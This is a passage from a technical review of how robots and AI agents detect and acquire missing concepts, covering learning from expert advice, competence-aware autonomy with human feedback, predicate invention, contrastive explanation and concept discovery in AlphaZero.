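Innes and Lascarides (2019), in *Learning Structured Decision Problems with Unawareness*, got similar results for one-off decisions, using randomly generated problems with 12, 24 and 36 variables. This makes it less likely that the benefit of keeping old results is specific to the coffee or Factory problem. However, the restarting agents in these experiments lost everything at once, so the comparison doesn't separate the value of keeping the probabilities of parent sets from the value of keeping the imaginary observations.

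The tests that varied the expert's tolerance are more relevant to missing concepts. The tolerance was 0.01, 0.1 or 0.5, and a more tolerant expert revealed fewer variables. In a typical run of the coffee problem with a tolerance of 0.5, the robot learned to buy and deliver coffee, and the expert never mentioned the action "get umbrella". The robot got wet in the rain for the rest of the run, but this made little difference to its total reward because staying dry was worth much less than delivering coffee. Innes and Lascarides report that the agent with the tolerant expert earned substantially less reward in Factory, where the expert had more to leave out.

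A missing umbrella is harmless, but the same rule could apply to a rare disaster. Suppose the delivery robot's expert has a tolerance of 0.1, in the units of the gas example. If gas is present on a fraction p of trips, always taking the corridor costs 1,000p on average, and the best policy costs 5p. The difference, 995p, is below 0.1 whenever gas is present on fewer than about one trip in 10,000. The expert could therefore say nothing about gas, let the robot drive into it about once every 10,000 trips, and still satisfy the theorem.

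The timing of the advice would be a problem even with a lower tolerance. The expert comments on the step the robot has just taken, and must then wait more than 10 steps before volunteering anything else. An apprentice can learn to make coffee this way, but a warning about gas would come too late if the robot had already entered the corridor. A designer could add an exception requiring the expert to speak before any action that might cause serious harm. The theorem doesn't require such an exception, and the experiments didn't include one.

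### Experts who make mistakes

Innes and colleagues note that human teachers might occasionally be wrong, and leave this to future work. The assumption that the expert is infallible is hard to relax because the robot relies on it to infer from conflicting advice that a variable is missing. If the expert can be mistaken, a conflict may mean either that the robot lacks a variable or only that one of the two remarks was wrong.

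If 5% of an expert's remarks are wrong, the chance of at least one error in 20 remarks is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Each error can lead the robot to ask what was different about two states that were the same in every relevant way. An expert who doesn't notice the mistake may find a difference, such as rain, and the robot will permanently add it to its vocabulary. An irrelevant variable does limited damage, because the robot can learn that it has no effect. False advice is worse, because the robot follows the default interpretation of that advice, even against its own data, until something contradicts it.

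Appelgren and Lascarides (2021) later tested two kinds of unreliable teacher in *Symbol Grounding and Task Learning from Imperfect Corrections*. They simulated a learner that stacks coloured blocks under rules it doesn't know, such as a rule that every red block must be on a blue one. A teacher corrects the learner when it breaks a rule.

One kind of teacher overlooked moves that broke no rule immediately but would make it impossible to finish the tower later. The learner made more errors with this teacher but seemed to become just as proficient eventually, because every correction it received was true. The other kind of teacher missed some immediate violations and also objected to some correct moves, perhaps after noticing an earlier mistake too late. This did much more harm. A learner that trusted every correction sometimes failed to learn the task at all and acted almost at random.

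Appelgren and Lascarides then gave the learner a separate variable for whether a correction applied to its latest move. This learner could treat a surprising correction as a probable mistake by the teacher, and it rarely failed completely. But the researchers gave it the teacher's exact error rate, which a robot working with a real person would have to estimate.

The coffee robot could use a similar method. When it received conflicting advice, it could compare the probability that the expert was wrong with the probability that its vocabulary lacked a variable, and ask only if a missing variable was likely enough. It would need an estimate of how likely a missing variable was, which reverse Bayesianism doesn't provide. Repetition would help, because carelessness would be an unlikely explanation if the expert recommended buying coffee on ten occasions and moving on ten others, all in what the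 robot represented as the same state.

### Experts who lack the concept too

If the expert's vocabulary is incomplete, the expert will judge the robot against the best policy that vocabulary can express. Suppose nobody in the office building knows that gas can leak into the corridor. An expert who considers the corridor safe will see the robot take the shortest route and find nothing to correct. If the expert's ignorance has no other effect, the robot may converge on the policy that the expert considers best. The tolerance β does not limit the harm from gas, because it applies to error measured by the expert's standards.

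In this case the expert would recommend the corridor on every trip, so neither advice about better actions nor a conflict in that advice can reveal the gas. The robot can still infer from its rewards that a variable is missing, even though no one in the building knows which one. After driving into gas, it has recorded two trips that are identical in its vocabulary but whose rewards differ by 1,000 units. It can then ask what else affects its reward.

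The expert would then have to answer "I don't know", which the procedure doesn't allow. In the 2018 version, the agent waits for the expert's answer before updating its model. The designer would have to add a rule for what the robot does in the meantime, such as staying out of the corridor while people look for the cause.

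## The campus delivery robot: inferring a missing feature from human feedback

The coffee robot can ask an expert what differed between two situations, but a person supervising a robot at work might only let it go ahead, refuse, or take over, without giving a reason. *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020) describes a method for a robot that gets only these reactions. The simulated robot in the paper delivers packages on a college campus. When a person's reactions in some situation look random, the robot searches the sensor data its planner ignores for a feature (another word for a state variable) that would explain them.

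### Four levels of autonomy

The campus has two kinds of obstacle, doors and crosswalks. The robot plans with a variant of an MDP in which every action has a cost and the aim is to reach the goal at the lowest cost. For each action, it also chooses how much to involve a person. *Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2022) later used the costs in this table for a simulated self-driving car.

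| Level of autonomy | What happens | Possible signals | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | A person performs the action | – | 10 |
| Verified | The robot asks first, and acts only if the person agrees | Approval, disapproval | 2, plus 3 for a disapproval |
| Supervised | The robot acts while a person watches | Override, no signal | 1, plus 10 for an override |
| Unsupervised | The robot acts alone | – | 0 |

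The robot keeps a feedback profile, an estimate of how likely each signal is in each situation. Its competence for an action is the level that would have the lowest cost if it knew exactly how the person would react. Competence therefore depends on the person as well as the machine, so a robot that can open a door but never gets permission has low competence at that door. Level-optimality is the share of states where the robot uses the level that matches its competence.

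Suppose that half of the closed doors are light and half are heavy, and that the person lets the robot open only the light ones. The robot's model records whether a door is open or closed, but not whether it is light or heavy, so the robot expects approval half the time. Asking costs 2, and a refusal adds 3 for the disapproval and 10 for the person to open the door. Asking at every closed door therefore costs an average of 2 + 0.5 × 13 = 8.5 per door, slightly less than the 10 for leaving every door to the person. A robot that could distinguish light doors from heavy ones would ask at the light doors and leave the heavy ones to the person, for an average of (2 + 10) / 2 = 6.

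If only 30% of the doors were light, the average cost of asking would be 2 + 0.7 × 13 = 11.1. The robot without the concept of size would then leave every door to people, including the light ones it could open.

### Searching the unused features

Basich and colleagues assume that a person gives the same signal in the same situation, apart from occasional errors. If the feedback looks random, the person is probably paying attention to something the robot's model leaves out. The robot has a complete list of features its sensors or other sources can supply, but its planner uses only some of them because each extra feature multiplies the number of states.

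1. The robot picks a state and action that it has met at least 30 times and for which it cannot predict any signal with enough confidence.
2. It splits its record of past feedback into 75% for training and 25% for validation.
3. It ranks the unused features by how strongly they correlate with the feedback in that state.
4. It adds the best candidate to the model provisionally and retrains the feedback profile.
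5. It checks the new profile on the validation data. The feature must improve the predictions by a set margin without making any predictable state unpredictable.
6. If the feature passes, the robot adds it permanently and plans with the finer set of states.

The cutoff for "enough confidence" is unclear. With four signals, the parameter that determines the cutoff must be below 0.75 by definition, but Basich and colleagues report using 0.95.

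In the paper's example, the feedback the robot has received at closed doors is 50% approval and 50% disapproval. Once the robot adds door size as a feature, the approval rate is 100% for light doors and 0% for heavy ones.

To rank a feature, the program finds the signal that correlates most strongly, positively or negatively, with each of the feature's values, then averages the strengths of those correlations. Suppose the robot has asked about 20 light doors, 18 of them red, and 20 heavy doors, 18 of them blue. Size has a correlation of 1 with approval, and colour has a correlation of 0.8, so the robot tries size first. If every light door were red and every heavy door blue, both features would score 1, and the robot would need to visit a building where this pattern doesn't hold.

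The campus robot can check a new feature against its past data because its sensors were already supplying that feature, whereas the coffee robot had never recorded its missing variable. The campus robot also keeps its old predictions about what its actions do. Basich and colleagues assume these predictions are accurate wherever people let the robot act alone, so the new feature only has to improve its predictions about people.

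They prove that the robot will eventually have no states where the feedback looks random, if it has access to the same finite list of features as the person, the person is consistent, and every situation keeps recurring. The proof relies on the features the person uses correlating with the feedback at least as strongly as any others. This can fail for single features. If someone approved light doors by day and heavy doors by night, each feature alone could have zero correlation with approval, even though the two together would predict it perfectly. The 2022 paper notes that some features help only in combination, and lets the robot test sets of them.

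### Decoys, and a route with one crosswalk

At the start of the experiments, the robot's planner used only the traffic at crosswalks and whether doors were open. The simulated person also considered the visibility at each crosswalk, the size of each door, and whether it opened by pushing or pulling. Basich and colleagues added decoys, which were features that the person ignored but that often matched the ones the person used. In one building, door colour matched door size perfectly. One-way streets also matched crosswalk visibility, with one exception. The person gave a random signal 5% of the time.

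In one experiment, each delivery had a random start and destination. Averaged over 10 trials, the robot that could add features reached nearly 100% level-optimality, both across all states and across the states it visited. A robot with a fixed set of features improved by only a few percentage points across all states. In another experiment, both robots repeated a single delivery. The fixed robot stayed below 40% level-optimality across visited states, more than 40 points behind the other robot, despite receiving over 100 more signals from the person. The robot that could add features chose none of the decoy features.

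But on the repeated delivery the robot also failed to find the missing crosswalk feature, visibility. Its route included only one crosswalk, and a crosswalk's visibility never changes in this simulation, so the robot could not learn that visibility matters. If someone later sent it to a crosswalk on a blind corner, its model would treat the two crosswalks as the same whenever they had the same traffic.

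A follow-up by the same group, *Improving Competence via Iterative State Space Refinement*, made the simulation harder by including pedestrian traffic, which the person considered but the robot could not sense. Over 200 random deliveries, the robot added door size, opening mechanism, visibility and hour of the day as features. The hour stood in for the number of pedestrians. The robot's level-optimality rose from about 93% of all states to roughly 100%. It started high because most states contain no obstacle, and the robot could already act alone in those.

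Basich and colleagues also tried the method on a TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot, in a building with push doors and pull doors. The robot first took the shortest route and needed help with a pull door. After adding door type to its model, it avoided that door but tried another pull door, because it did not yet have enough evidence that door type had caused the first refusal. After a second refusal, it took a longer route with only push doors. This single demonstration does not show how often the method would work in real buildings.

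### Why drivers take over

The 2022 paper includes data from two safety drivers in a real self-driving prototype, who could override the car by braking or accelerating. The car's model contained 11 features, and the strongest correlation between any feature and any kind of override was −0.549, so no single feature accounted for more than about 30% of the variation (0.549² ≈ 0.30). Basich and colleagues write that no correlation exceeded 0.4 in size, but two of their published correlations did.

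They conclude that the drivers were responding to things the model left out. One possibility they discuss is a car waiting behind, which makes no technical difference to passing an obstacle but may put social pressure on the driver. Weak correlations could also mean that the drivers were inconsistent or were reacting to combinations of features. The same feature correlated with the same kind of override at −0.146 for one of the two drivers and 0.255 for the other, so a feature that helps predict one person's overrides may not help with another's.

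Basich and colleagues then simulated a car and three kinds of passenger. A cautious passenger took over in snow or on rainy nights, a conscientious one was designed to avoid blocking the car behind, and a rushed one took over when the car waited too long. In a task where the car had to pass an obstacle, it reached 100% or nearly 100% level-optimality in the states it visited, with fewer than 50 signals from each passenger. Without the feature search, the car learned to hand over control in many situations it could have managed.

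Basich's dissertation, *An Introspective Approach for Competence-Aware Autonomy* (2023), extends this kind of system to several human operators and to feedback that people give in anticipation of the robot's next action.

### Rare dangers and missing sensors

The method adds existing concepts to the planner's model rather than creating new ones. Someone has already defined "door size" and given the robot a way to measure it, but left it out of the model to keep planning manageable. Adding it lets the planner distinguish states it used to treat as the same, and the new symbol is already grounded in the robot's measurements. If the office delivery robot had a gas sensor whose readings its planner ignored, a technician's refusals could lead the robot to use those readings. Without such a sensor, it could at best find a proxy.

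The hour of the day was a useful proxy for pedestrian traffic, but Basich and colleagues warn that proxies may cause problems where the correlation does not hold. A robot that learned during term time that crosswalks are busy at noon would ask for unnecessary help in the holidays. It might also cross without asking for help on a normally quiet evening when a concert had just ended.

Rare dangers are even harder to detect. If there is gas in the corridor on 1% of trips and the technician refuses permission only then, the robot receives 99% approvals. The method has to ignore disagreement that could be explained by human error, which occurred 5% of the time in the experiments. The follow-up paper makes this rule more precise by calculating how probable the record would be if one signal were always correct. Ten approvals and ten refusals from someone who errs 5% of the time have a probability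 of about 1 in 90 million, so the robot should suspect a missing feature. Exactly one refusal in 20 has a probability of about 38%, so the robot would treat it as a mistake.

After so many approvals, unsupervised autonomy would seem to carry the lowest penalty for the corridor, because it avoids the 2 units for asking. At that level, nobody would be there to refuse on the morning of a leak. *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (2020), the same group's paper introducing this kind of planner, requires the robot to get a person's permission before it tries a level of autonomy that it is not yet allowed to use. A technician who remembers the gas can refuse permission, and the robot will keep asking at the corridor.

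Basich and colleagues consider it an advantage that the robot can obey such limits without knowing the reasons for them. A person can forbid a robot to cross a pavement with black ice even if its sensors can't detect ice. However, this protection depends on the person, and the method assumes that they understand the robot well enough to stop any action it can't perform safely.

### Working backwards from a teacher's plan

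Sharma and colleagues do let the robot invent a predicate. They call their method domain concretization because it reverses the abstraction that left the predicate out. The robot learns from complete demonstrations. It sees the teacher's actions, but only the parts of each situation that its vocabulary can express.

In the packing example, the robot has to pack two items, starting with a glass one. Its plan has five actions: open a box, pick up the glass item, put it in, pick up the second item, and stack it on the first. The teacher's plan has six, because the teacher opens another box for the second item. Like the coolant on the hot 3D model, the extra step is a sign that the robot's model lacks something, so the robot searches for a more complete one.

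1. It creates a nameless predicate, `pred_1`, and lists the kinds of object it could apply to, such as an item, a box, or an item and a box together.
2. It tries adding this predicate to the preconditions, add lists and delete lists of its operators, and to the starting situation. It tries the smallest changes first, and adds further predicates only if one is not enough.
3. It tests each changed model against the demonstrations. In an acceptable model, the teacher's plan must reach the goal, every action in it must be necessary, and no cheaper plan may exist.
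4. It keeps all the acceptable models that need the fewest changes.

One model that passes makes `pred_1(lower item)` a precondition for stacking and leaves it false for the glass item. The robot has in effect created a symbol for "not fragile", although nothing in its model connects the symbol with breaking. Other models may fit equally well, such as one in which every item is fragile or one in which only the yellow items are.

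Given a new task, the robot looks for the plan most likely to succeed across all the candidate models. It treats the candidates as equally likely, and does the same for every combination of unknown starting facts. Suppose the only candidate model gives each new item a 1/2 probability of having `pred_1`. A plan that stacks something on one new item then works with probability 1/2, and a plan that does so with three different items works with probability 1/8. Putting each item in its own box is certain to work in this model if there are enough boxes. Fragility is now a known unknown, so the robot can plan cautiously even though it cannot detect which items are fragile.

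Sharma and colleagues tested the method on two standard planning problems, one about rovers that collect samples and take pictures and one about mining gold. They removed one, two or three predicates to create 14 incomplete models and gave the robot 134 new tasks. A planner that used the incomplete models without repairing them completed none of the tasks. The online version of the search, which takes one demonstration at a time and uses each failed test to suggest repairs, led to successful plans for all 134. A faster version that kept a random 20% of the options at each step succeeded on 121. The online version's plans were on average no more than 1.25 steps longer than plans made with the complete model.

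The time needed grew quickly with the number of missing predicates, as the online search shows in the rover problem:

| Predicates missing | Models examined | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200–400 | 11 seconds to 3 minutes |
| 2 | 26,600–32,000 | 8 to 28 minutes |
| 3 | 1,175,000 | About 7 hours |

These tests were easier than the fragile glass problem in one respect, because Sharma and colleagues removed only predicates that were false at the start and that some action could make true, such as whether a rover's camera is calibrated. A robot can satisfy such a condition by copying the teacher's calibration step, without sensing whether the camera is calibrated. But no action makes glass sturdy, so a packing robot has to recognise which items are fragile or avoid stacking. In a simulated packing scene, a robot that had seen a few demonstrations put the sturdy item in first and placed the fragile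 one carefully on top. Sharma and colleagues give no success rate for this problem. The packing vocabulary also already distinguished materials such as metal and glass.

The robot can compute a plan's probability of success only over the models it has found. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that a model can explain the demonstrations and still be incomplete, and they leave open the question of when the robot will recover the complete one. Their method also assumes that actions always have the same effects and that the teacher plans perfectly. If a teacher opened a second box out of habit, the robot would infer a property that doesn't exist.

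### Showing the robot what it missed

In related research, a person supplies the grounding by demonstration. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020), in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, consider a robot arm that learns what people want from their corrections. If someone pushes the arm away from a laptop, and none of the arm's features involves the laptop, its model explains the correction poorly. In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), the robot estimates how well its known features explain the person's input, and asks for a new feature if this confidence falls below a threshold. A clumsy push could also lower the robot's confidence, even if no feature is missing.

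The person then guides the arm from places where the feature is strong to places where it is weak, for example from directly above the laptop to well away from it. From these movements, the robot learns to calculate the feature from its raw state data. In the 2022 experiments, this took up to 20 movements for most features and up to 40 for complex ones. Unlike the campus robot, the arm does not need the feature to be on a list beforehand. The new feature also comes with a way to measure it, which `pred_1` lacks. *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lourenço, Bobu and colleagues, 2023) adds a check for whether a feature is missing or exists but fails in new surroundings. In the second case, the robot needs more varied training data instead of a new feature.

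By 2026, researchers were also working on how to interpret ambiguous behaviour. Someone who carries a cup past a laptop at a different distance each time may not care about the distance, or may have been concentrating on keeping the cup upright. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) uses this variation to decide which features the robot should ask about, but only among those already on its list. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) lets the person move the laptop while the robot's motion stays fixed, so the correction must be about the laptop.

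*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) again uses verbal feedback. When a person says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", a language model checks whether the robot's existing features cover the complaint. If they don't, the model names a new feature and writes code to calculate it. The model can also broaden an existing feature, such as from "laptop" to all electronics, and remove features that no longer matter. In one set of simulated tests, where 1 was the best possible score, an older method that could only add features scored 1.00 when the robot needed a new feature but 0.59 when it needed to broaden an existing one. The new feature doesn't have to come from a predefined list, but the code can use only the data and object descriptions that the robot already has. For a robot without a gas sensor, the code could calculate the distance to a gas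 pipe but not whether the pipe is leaking.

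## Asking people for concepts when an explanation cannot be found

A person who doubts a robot's plan can ask, "Why did you take the corridor and not the courtyard?" If the robot cannot find an answer in terms the person knows, the two may lack a shared concept. In *Symbols as a Lingua Franca for Bridging Human-AI Chasm*, Kambhampati, Sreedharan and colleagues (2021) propose that AI systems should detect such gaps and work with people to fill them.

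Many AI systems learn their own internal representations, which people cannot read. Kambhampati and colleagues accept this, but argue that such a system also needs a layer of symbols with human meanings. People could use this layer to ask for explanations and give advice, as McCarthy intended with the Advice Taker. Without the layer, people would have to learn the machine's representations or exchange raw images, videos and movements with it, which would take too much mental effort in complex tasks. Symbols that a machine invents for its own efficiency would not be enough, because they need not match any human concept. Designers would therefore collect the first concepts from people and ground them, for example with classifiers. Kambhampati and colleagues expect this first list to be incomplete in most cases.

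### "Why not walk through the skull?"

*Bridging the Gap* (Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues, 2020) describes the group's main implementation. The program needs an internal model that it can run as a simulator, and a list of yes-or-no concepts from people, each with a classifier. When the user suggests a different plan, called a foil, the program has to show that the foil would fail or cost more.

One of their examples comes from the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The agent plans to jump over a skull and reach a key, at a total cost of 20. The user asks why it doesn't simply walk left, through the skull. In the simulator that move fails, so the program looks for a precondition that was missing:

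1. It lists every concept that is false in the state where the move failed.
2. It samples other states by taking random walks from states in the plan or the foil.
3. Whenever moving left works in a sampled state, it removes every candidate that is false there, because an action cannot succeed without its preconditions.
4. When it has used up its budget of samples, it reports a remaining candidate.

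With three candidates, the search might go like this:

| State | Holding key | On top platform | No skull on left | Does moving left work? | Candidate removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next to the skull | No | No | No | No | – |
| Sample 1 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Holding key |
| Sample 2 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | On top platform |

The program can then answer that moving left requires no skull on the left. If nobody had given it a concept for the skull, the list would be empty after the second sample, and the program would report that its concepts are incomplete.

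The user might also ask why the agent doesn't attack the skull, which works but has a high cost. To answer, the program looks for a lower bound on the action's cost, which is the lowest cost it has observed in any sampled state where certain concepts hold. Here it finds that attacking with a skull on the left costs at least 500, far more than the whole plan. The program starts with one concept per step of the foil and allows more if the sum of the bounds does not exceed the plan's cost. If the sum is still too low when the program can use every concept, it again reports a gap.

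### What an empty list means

The search can expose merged states. Suppose the delivery robot has a detailed simulator that includes gas, but shares only its original four predicates with people. A technician asks why it avoided the corridor this morning. Any shared predicate that is false in the corridor with gas is also false in the same corridor without gas, where the robot can drive safely. Once the program samples the corridor without gas, it removes every candidate. The cost search fails too, because the lowest cost among states that look the same is 0, not 1,000. The program can discover the merged states by simulation, whereas the coffee robot needed conflicting advice from an expert.

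An empty list can also have a less serious cause, where the vocabulary is sufficient but the program needs to combine concepts. Suppose a door lets the robot through if it is unlocked or if the robot carries a staff card. The robot fails at a locked door without a card. One successful sample has an unlocked door and no card, and another has a locked door and a card, so the program removes both "unlocked" and "has a card" as candidates. It needs the defined predicate "unlocked or has a card". Sreedharan and colleagues note that a program can build such compounds in advance, without any work for the user. If it built every possible compound, only a pair of merged states could empty the list, but some of the surviving rules would be useless as explanations, such as one that just excludes the exact combination of concepts in which the action failed.

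The method can find only gaps between the internal model and the shared vocabulary. If the robot's simulator also lacks gas, the route through the corridor succeeds in simulation. A technician who asks "Why not the courtyard?" will get the answer that the courtyard costs 5 units more. Because the program has found an explanation, it reports no gap. The technician may still notice that the answer ignores the gas, but must then mention it unprompted.

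### Getting the missing concept

Sreedharan and colleagues suggest that once the program has found a gap, it could highlight the parts of the scene that most affect its decision and ask the user for concepts that apply there. They expect that if it just asked for more concepts, some of the answers would be irrelevant. The user, or a shared database, would supply positive and negative examples for training a classifier. The program would then repeat the search to check whether the new concept answers the original question. This would filter out many irrelevant suggestions, since the search removes any concept that is false in a state where the action succeeds.

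*Towards customizable reinforcement learning agents* (2022) describes PRESCA, a system that learns a missing concept when a user needs it to state a preference about how an agent should behave. To reduce the feedback it needs, PRESCA uses causal links between the new concept and known ones. For example, a robot that knew that open valves release gas could look for examples of gas where a valve is open, instead of asking about random places. The researchers tested PRESCA in the video game Minecraft and report that it could align the agent with the user's preference.

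### Tests in two games

Sreedharan and colleagues tested their program on four foils in *Montezuma's Revenge* and on variants of Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes a box to a target. In one variant, the player cannot push the box until a switch is on. In another, pushing costs 10 instead of 1 while the switch is off. In a third, pushing costs 10 instead of 1 from certain cells.

The researchers themselves chose ten concepts for each *Montezuma* screen. For Sokoban, they asked graduate students to play the game and describe the concepts that seemed relevant. Six students produced 25 concepts for the switch game, and seven produced 38 for the game with costly cells. The researchers kept 18 and 32, respectively, and added the negation of every concept. They used scripts to generate the training examples, including about 600 positive and 1,200 negative examples for most *Montezuma*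 concepts. The classifiers were more than 99% accurate on average, but few users would label that many examples by hand.

Even these classifiers were too unreliable for strict elimination, where a single mistake is enough to remove the correct precondition. If a classifier misses a concept in 0.28% of states, the chance of no such mistake in 500 samples is about 25% (0.9972^500). In some *Montezuma* tests, such mistakes emptied the list of candidates, so the program would have asked people for a concept it already had. Sreedharan and colleagues therefore gave each candidate a probability and removed it only when its probability fell below 0.01. With this change, the program found the correct explanation in every test.

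In every test, the program's vocabulary included the concept that the explanation needed. The results therefore show that the program can find an explanation when it has the necessary concept, but they do not measure how often it recognises that a concept is missing.

The user studies tested whether such explanations help people. In the first, 40 graduate students compared the program's explanation with a simpler one that named the failed action or listed the cost of each step. Of the 20 who saw explanations of failures, 19 preferred the version with concepts. For explanations of costs, the number was 16 out of 20 in the main text but 14 in the appendix. If people had no preference, at least 14 out of 20 would choose the version with concepts about 6% of the time, so 14 would be weak evidence.

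In the second study, participants played the switch game themselves and got an explanation whenever they tried an impossible move. One group read which condition was missing, while the other saw an image that highlighted the areas an AI player would attend to, including the switch. After discarding 12 participants who did not report having looked at the explanations, the researchers compared the remaining 48:

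| Explanation | Participants | Average time to finish | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing condition in words | 23 | 44 seconds | 36 |
| Highlighted image | 25 | 134 seconds | 53 |

Both differences were statistically significant. They support the claim that people benefit from explanations in symbols, at least when the alternative is a highlighted image.

### A wrong rule in the old vocabulary

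The program reports a gap only if no candidate explanation is left, so a false explanation can hide one. Suppose the delivery robot's simulator includes gas but its shared vocabulary doesn't, and the lights were off when the corridor foil failed. If the lights are on in 99% of the sampled states, the chance that they are on in 50 successful samples in a row is 0.99^50, or about 61%. If they are on in all 50, the program would tell the technician that the robot can use the corridor only with the lights on, and would not ask for the missing concept.

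Sreedharan and colleagues' probabilities offer some protection. If a concept starts with a probability of 0.5 of being a precondition, is true in a share r of all states, and is true in n successful samples, its probability becomes

```
P(precondition) = 1 / (1 + rⁿ)
```

For the lights, this probability is only 0.62 after 50 samples. A designer could require 0.9, which would take 219 samples and give many more chances to find a counterexample to the wrong rule. But the same threshold would have rejected the correct explanation for all four *Montezuma* foils. Three had a probability of about 0.5 and the fourth 0.86, because a condition such as "no skull on the left" is true almost everywhere, so seeing it again is weak evidence. More samples also won't help if the lights in the simulator go off whenever there is gas.

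Kambhampati and colleagues warn that this failure can also occur when a system uses its symbols to interpret behaviour rather than words, where it is harder to detect. One of the group's systems, SERLfD, learns from human demonstrations which of its known symbols matter most to the demonstrator. Such a system could settle on a rule expressed in its known symbols when the person was responding to something those symbols don't cover. Kambhampati and colleagues suggest that the system should always keep some uncertainty about any hypothesis it learns from people, but they give no procedure for doing so.

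How much this helps depends on what the system is uncertain about. Suppose gas leaks on five Mondays in a row, and each time the technician steers the robot across the courtyard. If the robot considers only rules about days of the week, it will be unsure which of those rules is right, but it won't consider that the reason could be something else, such as the gas leak. It also needs a hypothesis that the reason lies outside its vocabulary, like the "none of the above" that Karni and Vierø use.

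Ordinary updating would soon make the outside hypothesis negligible. Suppose it starts at 10% and predicts a detour each Monday with 50% probability, while the rule "avoid the corridor on Mondays" starts at 90% and predicts a detour with 95% probability. After the five detours, the outside hypothesis has a probability of 0.4%. If someone then repairs the pipe and the technician starts using the corridor on Mondays, the outside hypothesis becomes more probable than the rule only after three such Mondays.

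A designer could take "always" literally and never let the probability of the outside hypothesis fall below 10%. A single Monday in the corridor would then raise it to 53%, and the robot could ask what had changed. The robot would also ask after every mistake by the technician, on about one Monday in 20 if the 5% error rate in the rule is accurate. Those extra questions seem acceptable where a missed danger could be serious. However, if the leaks continue every Monday, the Monday rule keeps making correct predictions, so nothing prompts the robot to ask, and it will drive into the first leak that happens on a Tuesday.

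### Chess concepts that people lacked

Sometimes the machine has a useful concept that people lack. Kambhampati and colleagues suggest that a superhuman system might have to teach people new concepts, as tutoring software does. Researchers have studied this possibility with AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at chess by playing against itself, without training on human games.

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, first looked for concepts that people already had. They used up to 100,000 positions per concept to train a simple linear formula, called a probe, to predict the concept from the activity in one layer of AlphaZero's neural network. The probes could predict many human concepts, such as whether a player is in check. The network's relative piece values also approached the conventional ones during training. A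 successful probe shows that the information is present in the network, but not that the network uses it. Most of the patterns they extracted from the later layers also remained unexplained.

Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, found a similar change with depth in a different network that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but this fell to 50–65% in deeper layers.

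Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, then searched for concepts that people lacked. They represent a concept as a direction in the network's internal space, given by a vector v. The program compares AlphaZero's preferred sequence of moves with a worse one that it considered, and looks for the simplest v that satisfies

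```
v · (activity in the preferred line at step t)
    ≥ v · (activity in the worse line at step t)      for every t
```

A reversed version covers plans that avoid something. Most of the resulting vectors are useless or already familiar, so Schut and colleagues filter them in two ways.

The first test is whether another player can learn the concept. The student is an earlier version of AlphaZero that chooses the final version's move in fewer than 20% of the positions that illustrate the concept. It trains on some of these positions and is then evaluated on others. This test removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts. In the examples Schut and colleagues show, students learned more from positions that shared a concept than from random positions in AlphaZero's games.

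The second test is for novelty. The program reconstructs each vector from patterns in human games and from patterns in AlphaZero's games, and keeps the vector only if AlphaZero's patterns always reconstruct it better. This removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates, so about 17 of every 1,000 original vectors would pass both tests.

Four grandmasters who held or had held world championship titles took part in the teaching experiment. Each solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

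| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The grandmasters' combined score rose from 25% to 47% after the lessons. Scores rose for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and fell for 2. In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened the opposing king, then retreated it to the same square. The weakness later made a queen sacrifice possible. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of the four puzzles before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

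Schut and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept. They report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but given how many scores rose and fell, the standard error must be at least 0.3, so the evidence is weaker than their figure suggests. All four players had the same kind of lesson, and no comparison group studied unrelated puzzles. The players may therefore have learned to look for strange moves in general, although Schut and colleagues think this is less likely with such experienced players.

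The grandmasters learned to recognise the concepts without ever receiving names or descriptions for them. Sharma and colleagues' robot, by contrast, invented a symbol, `pred_1`, that it could not recognise in the world. Recognising a concept is enough for playing chess, but to use it in the shared vocabulary that Kambhampati and colleagues propose, people would also need a word for it and some agreement about when it applies.

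### New words for language models

*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) proposes that people and language models develop new words together, both for human concepts that models handle badly and for machine concepts that people lack. Its method adds a word to a model's vocabulary and trains only the word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it inside the model. The rest of the model stays frozen, so its output is unchanged unless someone uses the word.

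*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025) develops the method further. The researchers write requests such as "Give me a ___ answer", with the new word in the gap, and pair them with answers that show the concept. They use the model's usual answers as examples of what to avoid.

Here, a person decides in advance that a word is missing, whereas in Sreedharan and colleagues' approach a failed explanation prompts the request. The new word also has no explicit preconditions or effects that a planner could use. Because everything else is frozen, the word can only produce behaviour that the model was already capable of.

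The researchers can also ask the model what a new word means. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (2025) describes a word trained to produce single-sentence answers. The model gave "lack" as a synonym, which makes little sense to people, but its responses did become much shorter when the researchers asked for "a lack answer".

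## The toy truck builder: teaching parts and rules in conversation

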